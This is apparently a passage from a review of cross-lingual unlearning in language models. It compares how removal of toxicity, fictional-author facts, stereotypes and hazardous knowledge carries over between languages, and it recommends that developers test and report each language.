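The contrast may partly result from how the experiments were designed. The models learned toxic language from large amounts of text in many languages, but learned the fictional authors from brief fine-tuning, sometimes in only one language. Blum and colleagues showed that such differences in the data can determine whether a model merges its languages.

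Farashah and colleagues compared unlearning facts with unlearning stereotypes in the same model, Aya-Expanse. For stereotypes, they trained it to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing a nationality that matched the stereotype. Training in English alone substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages, whereas the effect of unlearning facts stayed mostly within one language. But the model may have learned to choose "Unknown" in general while keeping the associations behind the stereotypes.

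Some behaviours transfer poorly between languages. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly to other languages, including Chinese.

It is unclear whether results for hazardous knowledge would be closer to those for the fictional authors or those for toxicity. If a model learned its virology mainly from English papers, Lu and Koehn's 94% result gives some reason to expect English unlearning to reach other languages. But the false claims in their study came from a small set of news stories, and a model may have been trained on the same virology in several languages.

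### Testing each language

Shared components can save a developer a lot of work. Li and colleagues reduced toxicity in many languages without collecting examples in each one, and Lu and Koehn needed unlearning data in only two languages to remove false claims in nine. But sharing doesn't guarantee that removal will carry over to a particular language, and neither kinship between languages nor the amount of training text predicts transfer well enough to replace testing.

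In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Lizzo and Heck recommend that developers report which languages and other forms of a question they have tested. Translations also need checking, because a mistranslated question can make a model seem to have forgotten the answer. Bilingual reviewers approved 93% to 99% of the sampled translations of questions about fictional authors, depending on the language and script.
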